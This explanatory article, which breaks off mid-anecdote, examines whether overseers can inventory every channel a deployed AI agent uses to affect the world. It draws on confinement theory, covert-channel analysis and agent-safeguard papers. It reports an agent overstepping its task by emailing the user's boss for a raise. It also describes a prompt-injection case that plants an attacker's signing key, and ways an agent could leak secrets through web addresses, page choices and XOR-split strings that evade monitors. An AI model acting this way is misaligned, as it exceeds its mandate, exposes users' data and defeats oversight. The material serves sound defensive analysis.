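# Can overseers list every channel through which a deployed AI agent affects the world?

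## What a channel is and what a complete list would contain

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies deploy agents to write code, search the web, answer mail and buy things, all of which require contact with the world outside the agent. An *overseer* is anyone responsible for knowing what that contact consists of and limiting it, whether the developer who built the agent, the company that operates it, or the user who gave it a task. A *channel* is any route by which something the agent does can change what a person or system outside it sees, stores or does. A *channel inventory* is a written list meant to include every channel an agent has.

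Overseers usually start from the agent's list of tools. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) considered a short "agent card" that would tell users what an agent can do, but judged that listing every capability in detail "may be impractical". In their example, ChatGPT could browse the web but the code it ran could not reach the internet, so when a user asked for a chart of a public dataset, it plotted simulated data. A card with the line "can browse the web" would have been accurate but would not have warned the user about this limit.

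### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The software around the model, known as the *harness*, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model then generates text, which is either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, a request for a named operation with specific arguments, such as running the command that lists a folder's files. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and it stops when the model produces a message with no tool call.

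The model produces only text, and every outside effect comes from what other software does with that text. Bolin points out that the agent's output is more than its closing message. Often the main product is the code it has changed on the user's machine.

What the agent can do depends on its tools. Access to a file system lets it read, create, change and delete files. A browser lets it load pages, fill in forms and act as the user on any site where the user has logged in. A shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, allows much more than either. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent can do whatever the user could do from the command line. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts a coding agent's effects into reading, writing and executing, and calls executing the broadest. An unrestricted command can reach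 the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install new software, all with the user's privileges.

An overseer therefore learns very little from the number of tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found designs ranging from a single shell tool to more than 109 built-in tools. Having only one tool does not make that agent the most restricted of the eleven, because a shell can run any program. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that a fixed catalogue, by contrast, exposes only the functions that the deployer authorised. An overseer could write "shell: anything the user can do" and call the inventory complete, but that would be an *over-approximation*, a list that includes everything that might happen and therefore much that never does.

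### A bug-fixing assistant and the channels people forget

Suppose a small company asks an assistant to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on customers' invoices. The assistant has a shell, a browser, an email account and access to the shared repository that holds the project's code and its history. It runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the faulty file, and runs the tests again. It also looks up a software library's documentation on the web. Then it saves the change to the repository and emails the colleague who reported the bug.

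This assistant has more channels than the obvious ones, which are the commands it runs, the files it edits, the code it saves to the repository, the web forms it fills in and the emails it sends.

One channel is the web address. When the assistant opens the documentation page, the site's owner receives the exact address it requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes attackers who trick a model into requesting an address that contains private data. The user may not see the request, because it can happen in the background while the agent loads an image or previews a link.

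Logs are another channel. Most servers add every request to a log file, according to the standard for web requests, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*. This includes requests the standard classes as safe because the sender asks for no change. The assistant's software keeps records too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. If the assistant reads a customer's record, a copy can end up in this file, where other programs may find it.

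An agent can also affect the world through files that another program later runs. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a common test runner, which loads and executes the project's code. An agent with permission only to edit files and run tests can therefore run any code it writes. The company's build server may run the same file again that night, with passwords the agent never had.

The assistant may also leave a comment in the code to explain its fix. If a different agent opens the file a week later, the comment becomes part of that agent's prompt. Comments, files, posts, emails and memory entries are all *artifacts*, things an agent leaves behind that a person or program can read later.

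Even an agent's reply to its user can cause contact with an outside server. Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a chat message to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that if a chatbot puts a link in its answer, the chat program may therefore contact the linked server before anyone clicks.

### Sources, sinks, labels and prompt injection

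The comment in the code carries information out of one agent and into another. Security engineers call a place where data enters an agent a *source*. For the bug-fixing assistant, the sources are the repository's files, the test output, web pages and incoming mail. A *sink* is an operation through which the agent can cause an outside effect, such as sending an email or running a command. Loading a web page involves both, since the agent sends out the address and receives the page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines both terms from the attacker's side, with a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

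*Prompt injection*, which is text that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction, connects the two. Bouras and colleagues describe a case very similar to the invoice bug. A developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. A test file from a malicious contributor prints an official-looking note saying that a signing key has changed and that the build will work again once the new key is in place. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can use it to forge login credentials. The researchers planted injections in five repair tasks and ran agents under several existing permission schemes. Depending on the scheme, the injected action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs.

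An overseer cannot leave a channel off the list just because the task never calls for it, since the text that steers the agent may come from someone who wants the agent to do something else.

One family of defences attaches a *label*, or taint, to data to record where it came from or who may see it. *Information-flow control* uses these labels to decide which data may reach which sink. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it as labelling data by provenance and refusing it at sensitive sinks. In the signing-key case, a rule could stop data labelled "test output" from reaching the file that holds the key.

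### How much a web address can carry

Reading a web page seems like the least risky thing on the assistant's list, so it is worth working out what the site's owner could learn from it. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out a standard alphabet of 64 symbols that are safe in web addresses: 26 capital letters, 26 small ones, ten digits, the hyphen and the underscore. Since 64 is 2⁶, each symbol carries 6 bits. If an address has room for ten characters that the agent can choose freely, the number of possible addresses is

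64¹⁰ = 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸,

and one request carries 60 bits to whoever runs the site.

The digital-rights group EFF calculates that about 33 bits are enough to single out one person from everyone on Earth. Ten characters could therefore identify a person and leave 27 bits, enough to answer 27 yes-or-no questions about them. A sixteen-digit card number, at a little over 53 bits, would also fit.

An agent can still send information when it cannot choose the characters in an address freely. If the overseer allows only 1,024 fixed pages on one site, the choice of page in each request carries 10 bits, so six requests in a row carry 60 bits again. The site's owner has to know the code, but an injected instruction can supply one. OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent index has already recorded that address on the public web. This blocks an address made up to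 hold a secret, but a sequence of choices among public addresses would still carry information, though more slowly.

These figures are capacities, or upper limits. Ten characters could carry at most 60 bits, and an ordinary request for a documentation page reveals nothing private. But a low capacity offers little reassurance. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a capable agent can use whatever capacity is left to send the most damaging fact available, and revealing whether somebody has a particular diagnosis takes a single bit.

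### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, raised this worry about computers that ran many people's programs side by side. A *customer* runs somebody else's program, the *service*, on confidential data. The customer can already keep the service away from all other data, but the service can still cause harm in two ways. It may do its job badly, though the customer can then at least use the wrong output as evidence for a complaint. It may also pass the confidential data to its owner, generally without the customer ever knowing. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

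Lampson listed seven leaks, numbered from 0:

- **0.** A service with memory stores the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
- **1.** It writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- **2.** It writes to a temporary file, which the owner reads before the file disappears.
- **3.** It sends a message to a program that its owner controls.
- **4.** It encodes data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits; getting to zero is harder.
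- **5.** It signals by opening and closing files that it has permission only to read.
- **6.** It varies how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running alongside watches the machine's performance.

Leak 5 at first seems to involve no writing. Some systems prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it. The service opens a file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0, and the owner's program tries to open the same file and reads the bit from whether it gets an error. Three files are enough for a steady stream: one holds the current bit, one announces that a bit is ready, and one acknowledges receipt. Leak 6 is noisier, but a suitable code gets the data through reliably as long as there is any effect on performance.

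Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. *Storage* channels are anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read, immediately or later. All the leaks except 4 and 6 use them. *Legitimate* channels are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the bill. *Covert* channels are routes nobody built to carry information, such as the load on the machine. The bug-fixing assistant has all three. Its code comments and log files are storage channels, its emails are legitimate channels, and the timing of its web requests is a covert channel. The ten characters in a web address resemble the bill because they add extra information to an output the assistant needs.

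A program with no memory that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson dismissed such total isolation as impractical. He instead proposed a *transitivity* rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. Present-day agents fit this scheme badly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves notes for itself and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session, so the memory that makes leak 0 possible is a product feature. Bolin reports that in Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) covers the built-in shell tool but not tools from outside servers that the user connects. Under Lampson's rule, the overseer would have to either trust each of those servers or confine it.

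He proposed that the customer determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could refuse the job. The operating system would hold the machine's load to an agreed pattern, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Where this is too wasteful, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

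All of this depends on having the list. Lampson wrote that the channels through an operating system are "surprisingly large" in number "but certainly not infinite", and that its designer must enumerate them all and block each one. In the next sentence he conceded that there is unlikely to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. These statements are consistent, since a finite set can have members nobody has thought of, but they leave the designer unable to tell when the list is complete. Lampson assumed for the sake of argument that his own examples, the full range he had been able to think of, were sufficient. Theorists later proved limits on what any search for channels can establish, and evaluators of secure computer systems tried to carry out such searches in practice.

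He also gave no argument for his claim that the number of channels is finite. The claim is plausible for an operating system with a fixed body of code, but less obvious for an agent that can install software and open accounts on new websites while it works.

### Four things a list can be complete about

A list of channels can be complete in four different senses, and later sections cover each one. For example, if the bug-fixing assistant made a web request with ten characters of a customer's record in the address, that request would appear differently in each kind of list.

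| A list of | records | Entry for this request |
|---|---|---|
| interfaces | points of exit | the browser's network connection |
| flows | data passing through them | ten characters from the customer's record, sent to the site's owner |
| effects | immediate changes outside | a new line in the site's access log |
| consequences | what follows from those changes | the site's owner identifies the customer and contacts them |

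A complete list of an agent's interfaces can still omit many of its effects. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, sends every outside effect through a small fixed set of channels, such as file and network, and assumes that no others exist. If that assumption holds, the list of interfaces is complete, but it doesn't show what the agent will do with them. Bansal and colleagues imagine a holiday-planning agent that emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, because a bigger budget would make for a better trip. Email was on that agent's list of interfaces, but few overseers would have thought to list a request for a raise among its possible effects.

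An incomplete list of tools can still cover every class of effect being tracked. In one coding-agent session that *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined, 100 tools were not visible at the start, but the visible ones could already produce all ten classes of effect on the study's list because one of them was a shell.

Consequences are the hardest to list because they have no natural stopping point. The repaired invoice code may break a partner company's accounting software a month later. Whether it does depends on the partner's code, which the overseer may never see. Consequences are also hard to undo. Claude Code can restore the files it has edited, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions that affect remote systems such as databases.

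## What can be proved about complete lists

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel. Later work in theoretical computer science strengthens his doubt in some cases and removes it in others, depending on what the list must contain and whether it may include things that never happen.

### Why no method gives an exact list for arbitrary code

Suppose an overseer wants a list of every file a piece of code will ever write, and no others. No general method can produce such a list.

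Take any program *p* and build a second program, *q*, that does two things in order:

1. It runs *p* inside a simulator that has only scratch memory, so *p* cannot touch a real file.
2. If *p* finishes, *q* writes one line to a file called report.txt.

So *q* writes the file exactly when *p* finishes. If a tool could tell, for every program, whether that program ever writes report.txt, then running the tool on *q* would show whether *p* finishes. But deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes is the *halting problem*, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. (If one did, a program could run the solver on itself and then do the opposite of the solver's answer.) The tool therefore cannot exist. If the second step instead copies a customer's record into the file, the same argument rules out an exact list of flows.

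Observation can confirm that an item belongs on the list, but it cannot always rule one out. If an overseer runs *q* and report.txt appears, it belongs on the list. If it has not appeared after a week, *p* may be looping forever or may need another day. A list built by observation can therefore contain no false entries, yet the overseer may never be able to tell that it is complete.

The same limit appears in a setting without general-purpose programs. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled access rights as a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each file or other object, and the rights in the cells. A few simple commands, such as "if Sam owns this file, let Joe read it", change the table. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

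In their proof, the table simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each process in the table stands for one square of the machine's tape, its rights to itself stand for the symbol in that square, and each command carries out one step of the machine. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that answered every safety question would therefore solve the halting problem.

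Harrison and colleagues noted that someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. They gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each make a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard that restricted problem is, but the Turing-machine construction does not depend on that proof.

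They also drew a comparison with grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars of a kind that can be tested for ambiguity. An overseer could similarly have the agent act through a restricted language whose effects a checker can work out, instead of through a shell.

A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. The overseer can run the program until it stops or until the machine returns to an earlier state, after which it must loop forever. This helps very little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Harrison and colleagues proved that their own question becomes decidable when commands cannot create new processes or files, but that it still belongs to a class of problems that probably need exponential time.

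### Lists that contain too much

The halting problem does not prevent anyone from listing the interfaces of a fixed machine. An engineer can write down a server's network connections and disks without knowing what code it will run, though the engineer may forget one or overlook something physical, such as the machine's power consumption.

An over-approximation also remains possible for every program. "Any input may affect any output" is always a correct list of flows, and an overseer can produce it without reading the code. But it is useless because it gives no reason to treat one program differently from another.

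Practical analyses aim for a tighter list. Given *q*, a sensible analyser reports "may write report.txt" without trying to work out whether *p* finishes. If *p* never finishes, this report is a false alarm. The halting argument implies that any analyser that always gives an answer and never misses a real effect must raise some false alarms, though how many is an empirical question.

### Noninterference

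If an assistant leaks information through its choice of permitted web pages, a list of the files it wrote would not reveal the leak. To catch it, an overseer needs a definition of what it means for no information to get out. Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard one, *noninterference*, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, stresses that this policy is separate from the model of the system it applies to. Whether a system satisfies the policy depends on what the model includes.

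The test compares two runs. Take any sequence of commands *w*, and let *w′* be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. Noninterference requires that, for every *w*,

what the second group sees after *w* = what the second group sees after *w′*.

For the bug-fixing assistant, the secret could be a customer's record and the observer could be the owner of a documentation site. The requirement is then that changing only the record never changes the requests the site receives.

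One observed run cannot establish this. Suppose one assistant always opens page 3 of the documentation, while another opens page 3 if the customer is behind on payments and page 5 otherwise. When the customer is behind, both assistants open page 3 and the site's two logs are identical. Only the first assistant satisfies noninterference, but a more detailed log of the requests would not reveal this, because the assistants differ only in what they would have done for a customer who was not behind.

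McLean pointed out in the 1990s that, for this reason, noninterference is a property of a system's whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider later named such properties *hyperproperties*. Most practical safeguards, however, watch one run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) draws on Schneider's 2000 result that a mechanism that checks each step of a run can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where any violation occurs at a definite moment. "Never email the payroll file" is a safety property. The assistant that signals with pages 3 and 5 breaks noninterference, but no single request is the violation.

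A monitor could instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as that the assistant contacts no website after reading a customer's record. This prevents the leak but also stops an assistant that leaks nothing, so it is another over-approximation. A weaker condition, explicit secrecy, covers only data that a program copies or rewrites into its output, so it would miss information leaked through the choice between pages.

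An overseer who controls the test can also run the assistant twice with different records. If the requests differ and nothing else has changed, there is interference. If they match, the overseer has checked only two records out of what may be an enormous number. Language models usually sample their output randomly, so two runs can differ even with the same record, and the overseer has to compare frequencies over many runs.

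Randomness also makes it harder to say what counts as a leak. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* gives an example with two users who have secrets and a third who should learn nothing about them. The first user writes a message in bits. The second generates a random bit for each message bit, and the system combines each pair by XOR, which gives 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The third user sees only the result. Noninterference fails because removing the first two users' actions changes what the third user sees. Yet if the random bits are fair, the third user learns nothing about the message.

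A looser definition, *nondeducibility*, accepts this system because the outsider can never rule out any message. It would still accept the system if the "random" bit were 0 in 99% of cases, even though the outsider could then read each message bit directly and be right 99% of the time, gaining about 0.92 bits of information per bit sent. A useful definition of a complete list has to take probabilities into account so that it rejects this leaky version but accepts the harmless original, which noninterference rejects.

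### Browne's complete sets

In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, Browne (1994) defined completeness for systems that handle secret and public data together. An analysis is complete when the covert channels the analyst has found account for everything that leaks.

His example is a machine with two secret input bits and three public output bits. At each tick of a clock, the machine reads the inputs and picks an output pattern at random, with probabilities that depend on the inputs. All that matters is whether the pattern contains an odd or an even number of 1s:

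| Secret inputs | Chance of each even pattern (000, 011, 101, 110) | Chance of each odd pattern (001, 010, 100, 111) | Total chance of an odd pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3/56 | 11/56 | 44/56 ≈ 79% |
| 0, 1 | 13/72 | 5/72 | 20/72 ≈ 28% |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 12/16 = 75% |
| 1, 1 | 1/32 | 7/32 | 28/32 = 87.5% |

Someone who watches only two of the outputs learns nothing about the secret. For example, the first two outputs are both 0 when the whole pattern is 000, which is even, or 001, which is odd. The chance of this is 3/56 + 11/56 = 1/4 with inputs 0, 0 and 13/72 + 5/72 = 1/4 with inputs 0, 1. The same holds for every row and every pair of outputs, so each pair looks like two fair coin tosses whatever the secret is, and a single output looks like one fair coin toss.

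Someone who watches all three outputs can count how often the pattern is odd. If the inputs stay fixed, about 2,200 ticks are enough to tell the two closest settings (75% and 79%) apart with about 98% accuracy. Telling the other settings apart takes far fewer ticks.

An agent could use the same trick. The bug-fixing assistant might leave a random-looking string in a code comment and put the XOR of that string and a customer's card number in a web address. Either string alone reveals nothing about the card number, but anyone who can read both the repository and the site's log can recover it.

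Browne imagined two analysts who each draw up a list of channels for the machine. Analyst A's list is long and includes channels that combine several outputs, but none of them involves the second output. Analyst B's list is much shorter. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, meaning it carries no information when used alone. Browne's definition nevertheless counts B's list as complete and A's as incomplete.

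For Browne, a covert channel is anything an observer can compute from the system's output. A set of channels is *complete* if an observer who reads all of them together learns as much about the secret as one who sees the entire output. In symbols, for every possible secret *w*,

Pr(secret = *w* | output, channels, permitted knowledge) = Pr(secret = *w* | channels, permitted knowledge),

where "permitted knowledge" is whatever the observer is allowed to know anyway. The equation has to hold however the secret was chosen.

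Suppose all four input settings are equally likely and the machine outputs 111. Analyst A's channels show only that the first and third outputs are 1. Every setting produces that result a quarter of the time, so each keeps its 25% probability. The full output shows an odd pattern, which is unusual for inputs 0, 1, so the probability of that setting falls to about 10%. The two sides of the equation differ, so A's list is incomplete. B's channels together determine all three outputs, so the full output adds nothing. A list of three entries, one for each output, would be enough.

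It is therefore risky to prune an inventory by testing its entries one at a time. A channel that carries nothing alone may carry a lot in combination with others, so deleting it can make a complete list incomplete. Knowing that a list is complete is also not enough to determine how much leaks through its channels. Browne separated these questions, calling the task of finding enough channels the scope problem and the task of measuring their joint leak the quantification problem.

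A complete set of channels stays complete when an analyst adds more. The set already reveals as much as the full output does. Extra channels cannot reduce what an observer learns, and they cannot add to it, because every channel is computed from that output. Without this property, an analyst could declare a list complete, add an entry and find that the total leak had grown, as happens when Analyst A adds the second output.

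### The entropy conservation law

Browne also turned the definition into an accounting rule. Imagine an onlooker who knows everything permitted at their level, possibly some secrets as well, and who never misses an output. The rule is that for a complete set of channels,

uncertainty in the output = uncertainty in the channels + noise.

Uncertainty here means *entropy*, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The rule must hold for every such onlooker. If the list of channels is incomplete, the right-hand side is too large for at least one of them, because the analyst has counted some of the secret's effect as noise.

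Suppose, for example, that the three-output machine draws its inputs afresh at each tick, with all four settings equally likely, and that the onlooker knows the inputs. To the onlooker, the output has 2.74 bits of uncertainty on average: 2 bits for any pair of outputs and 0.74 for the remaining one, which somebody who knows the inputs can partly predict. Analyst A's channels account for 2 bits. The remaining output, the second, has 0.91 bits of apparent noise to somebody who doesn't know the inputs. The total is 2.91 bits, and the excess of 0.17 bits is exactly the information about the secret that leaks at each tick and that A's list misses. The channels on B's list account for all 2.74 bits, leaving no noise.

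So a failed balance proves that a channel is missing. But checking the balance is difficult for a real system. Browne conceded that there may be no easy way to decide whether a set of channels passes, that a failure may not show where the missing channel is, and that adding channels until the set passes might never end. He recommended designing special-purpose systems in which the complete set follows from the structure, instead of analysing arbitrary ones.

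An analyst also can't stop after checking small combinations of outputs. Browne proved that for any number of outputs, there can be a system in which the full set leaks but every smaller combination has zero capacity. With 20 outputs, there are over a million combinations. He suggested that leaks hidden this deeply tend to be small, so an extensive search that finds only weak channels would be reassuring. This may be true of accidental leaks, but it is false for deliberate ones, which would include those from an agent under an attacker's control. A designer can make 19 outputs random and set the last so that the XOR of all 20 equals a secret bit. Any 19 of them are then noise, but all 20 together reveal one bit at every tick.

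The larger limitation is that Browne's model starts with a system whose whole output is already specified, and defines channels as functions of that output. If the machine also gets warmer when an input is 1, and the analyst has not included temperature in the output, B's list still counts as complete. The theorem can test whether a list of flows is complete, but the analyst must first supply a complete list of interfaces. Given that list, a complete set of channels is trivial to find, because the entire output counts as a single channel. An overseer who records everything that crosses the machine's boundary is in effect using that set, and *Kairos* takes this approach.

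### Guarantees for agents

Two recent papers prove positive results about AI agents that hold even if the agent is malicious. Their methods refuse any action that comes without adequate evidence. This avoids the halting problem because nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the people who rely on an agent write formal conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and attaches a mathematical proof to each tool call. The Airlock checks the proof with a small program and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy. If the agent cannot find a proof, it has to try something else.

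The running example is an agent that arranges a family's trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the designated consulate. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects the call because no valid proof exists that this recipient is approved, so it doesn't need to detect that the email is a prompt injection. If the agent has already committed 900 euros, the Airlock also rejects a further booking capped at 1,200, because there is no valid proof that the total will stay within the limit.

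Each proof relies on a *transition model* of the tool, which is a description of every state the tool might lead to. If *C* is the contract's condition, the agent must prove that from every starting state consistent with what it can see,

the model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows satisfies *C*.

The first clause stops a call from passing just because the model fails to cover it. The model must include every outcome that can occur, though it may also include some that never do. It is therefore an over-approximation, which is useful if it is tight enough for some calls to pass.

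Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed protection then holds in the world from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever agent is inside. The theorem has seven assumptions, including a sound proof checker, transition models that cover everything the tools can do, and records that describe the world correctly. The seventh is isolation. Apart from the calls that the Airlock runs for it, nothing the agent does may change the protected system, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs. This is a form of *complete mediation*, the condition that every outside effect passes through a checkpoint.

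They also consider what happens without isolation. Suppose the agent makes a payment by a second route and exceeds the budget. If the Airlock's records don't change, they no longer match the world. If the records do change and the transition model did not allow for this, the model was incomplete. The overseer could enlarge the model to include everything the agent might do by the second route, but then any call might break the contract, so the Airlock would have to refuse every call. The practical result of assuming that "anything may affect anything" is a system that stays safe but does no work.

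Isolation is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover every effect it could have through it. The overseer still needs a list of those effects. The recommended sandbox has no network route "except to its model provider if the contract allows it". That exception is a channel, since the provider receives whatever the agent puts into its prompts.

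The guarantee also does not amount to noninterference. The contract's conditions are safety properties, and the agent can choose any action that satisfies them. If two hotels qualify, the agent's choice between them can convey one bit to anyone who sees the booking. The contract protects the passport better, because the Airlock holds the document and the agent never receives its contents.

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) study agents whose actions pass through several safeguards in a row. The chain can fail even if each safeguard works correctly. In their example, a policy check approves a payment to a merchant listed under an alias. A later component is supposed to replace the alias with the merchant's account number, but it inserts an attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid because it shows only which component produced the message.

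CONTINUITY requires evidence for every such change. A trusted directory has to certify that this alias corresponds to this account. The last checkpoint before the outside world, the *finality sink*, accepts an action only if an unbroken chain of evidence links it to an authorised request. Zheng and Yang prove that if seven conditions hold, every effect in the protected classes has such a chain, even when an attacker controls the model's plans. The seventh condition is again complete mediation. A companion result is that if even one reachable path bypasses the checkpoint, the guarantee fails for that whole class of effects.

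Zheng and Yang's tests give this limited support. In a simulated world with no language model, the full system let through none of 2,560 constructed attacks, which covered 32 kinds of fault in four domains. The strongest partial combination of safeguards let through 65.6%. When they switched off complete mediation alone, 24 of the 128 pairings of fault and domain became exploitable again. They designed the faults themselves, so the full system's result shows that the program meets its specification but doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

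The theorem also excludes covert channels, and the people who deploy the agent must make the inventory themselves. They have to name the classes of effect they want to protect and send every equivalent route through a checkpoint. Zheng and Yang note that email, web requests, a browser, a shell and a remote agent may all be able to send out the same data. If an overseer puts a checkpoint on the email tool but forgets that the browser can open a webmail page, the data can still leave through the browser, even though every proof about the email tool remains correct.

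## How complete the lists for earlier computer systems were

Zheng and Yang leave the channel inventory to the people who deploy the agent. Evaluators of secure operating systems had the same job from the 1980s onwards, and they missed channels even though their conditions were much easier. The systems ran a fixed body of code and offered programs a limited set of operations, and the developers could usually read all of the source.

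### The shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer proposed one of the most widely used methods for finding covert channels in 1983. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, sets out its steps. The method is based on the idea that two programs can communicate only through something they share, so the analyst lists everything shared and marks which operations can read each item and which can change it.

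A toy system has four operations. *Lock* reserves a file or releases it. *Open* opens a file, or returns an error if another program has locked it. *Write* adds data to a file if the disk quota that all programs share has room, and turns on a warning when the quota is nearly full. *Log in* displays the warning if it is on.

The analyst draws a matrix with the attributes of shared resources as rows and the operations as columns, then goes through the operations one at a time, entering R where the operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.

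| Attribute | Lock | Open | Write | Log in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file is locked | R, M | R | | |
| Space used from the quota | | | R, M | (R) |
| Warning that the quota is nearly full | | | M | R |

The R in brackets marks an indirect read, which the analyst fills in afterwards. *Log in* doesn't read the space used directly, but it shows a warning that *Write* turns on depending on the space used, so anyone who logs in learns something about that space. In general, if one operation reads *x*, and some operation changes *x* after reading *y*, then the first operation also indirectly reads *y*. The analyst applies this rule until no new marks appear.

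Any row with both an R and an M is a candidate, which here means all three. The analyst then decides which of four descriptions fits each one:

- The two programs may communicate legally anyway.
- Nobody could learn anything useful from it.
- The sender and the receiver are the same program.
- It is a potential covert channel.

If each program had its own quota, only that program could see how much space it had used, and the row would be harmless. With a shared quota, the row is a potential channel whenever the security policy forbids one program from passing information to another. The last step is to check whether a potential channel could work in practice, since some depend on conditions that never arise while the system runs.

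The method is good at finding indirect reads, but only among the rows the analyst has drawn. In the toy system, *Write* probably takes longer when the disk is busy, so the matrix should also have a row for how busy the disk is. The analyst could not work out from the three existing rows that this one is missing.

### What the US criteria asked for

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. It graded systems from D (lowest) to A (highest). From class B2 upwards, developers had to "conduct a thorough search for covert storage channels" and measure or estimate the maximum number of bits per second each channel they found could carry. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods. No class required developers to prove that they had found every channel.

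Gligor considered a search credible if independent evaluators could apply the same method to the same material and get the same results. This rules out guesswork, but two teams using the same method will also miss the same channels. Gligor described the purpose of the analysis as finding "(hopefully all)" illicit ways for information to get out.

How complete a list was depended heavily on the material used to build it. At class B2, developers could work from reference manuals and an informal description of the system's design. Gligor compared this approach with an automated analysis of source code for three internal variables of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. The matrix built from the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations found in the manuals, more than half of the R and M marks came only from the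 source code. Three variables are a small sample, and better manuals would have given a better result. But an overseer who builds an inventory from the descriptions of an agent's tools is in much the same position as an analyst working from the manuals.

Formal specifications were incomplete too. When Honeywell's engineers matched the code of SCOMP, a secure system, against its specification, they found a significant amount of code that the specification didn't cover. This included code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging, which they had classed as irrelevant to the security policy. Gligor pointed out that this code could still contain variables that work as storage channels.

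### Counting real channels and false alarms

Some false alarms are unavoidable, as the halting argument showed, but the flow-analysis tools of the 1980s raised a great many. These tools attached a rule to each statement in a specification. For example, copying *b* into *a* moves information from *b* to *a*, so *a* must be at least as secret as *b*. The tools then tried to prove that every rule held, and an analyst examined any rule left unproved.

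For SCOMP, 68 rules remained unproved. According to Gligor, 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels and the other 54 were false alarms. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, of which one was real.

Many of the false alarms occurred because the tools needed a fixed secrecy level for every variable, but an operating system variable's level can change depending on which program is using it. In one example from Secure Xenix, the flagged flow could happen only after the system had checked that both programs were allowed to take part, so the flow was legal.

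Skilled people took a long time to sort the real channels from the false ones. Applying a more precise method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. In a Unix system, between about ten and forty operations could alter or view a typical channel variable, and the analyst had to consider each of them.

The 54 false alarms show how much unnecessary work the SCOMP tool created, but not how many channels it missed. The tool analysed a specification, so a channel that existed only in the code could not appear among the 68. The Secure Xenix comparison does measure omissions, but it counts operations and marks in a matrix rather than channels.

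### A proved kernel that still had a channel

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a short retrospective, Millen recalls a meeting at the research organisation MITRE about an experimental *kernel*, the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Millen had just proved "with mathematical exactitude" that this kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard security model of the time. Its main rules are that a program may not read data above its own security level or write data to a lower one. Then the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

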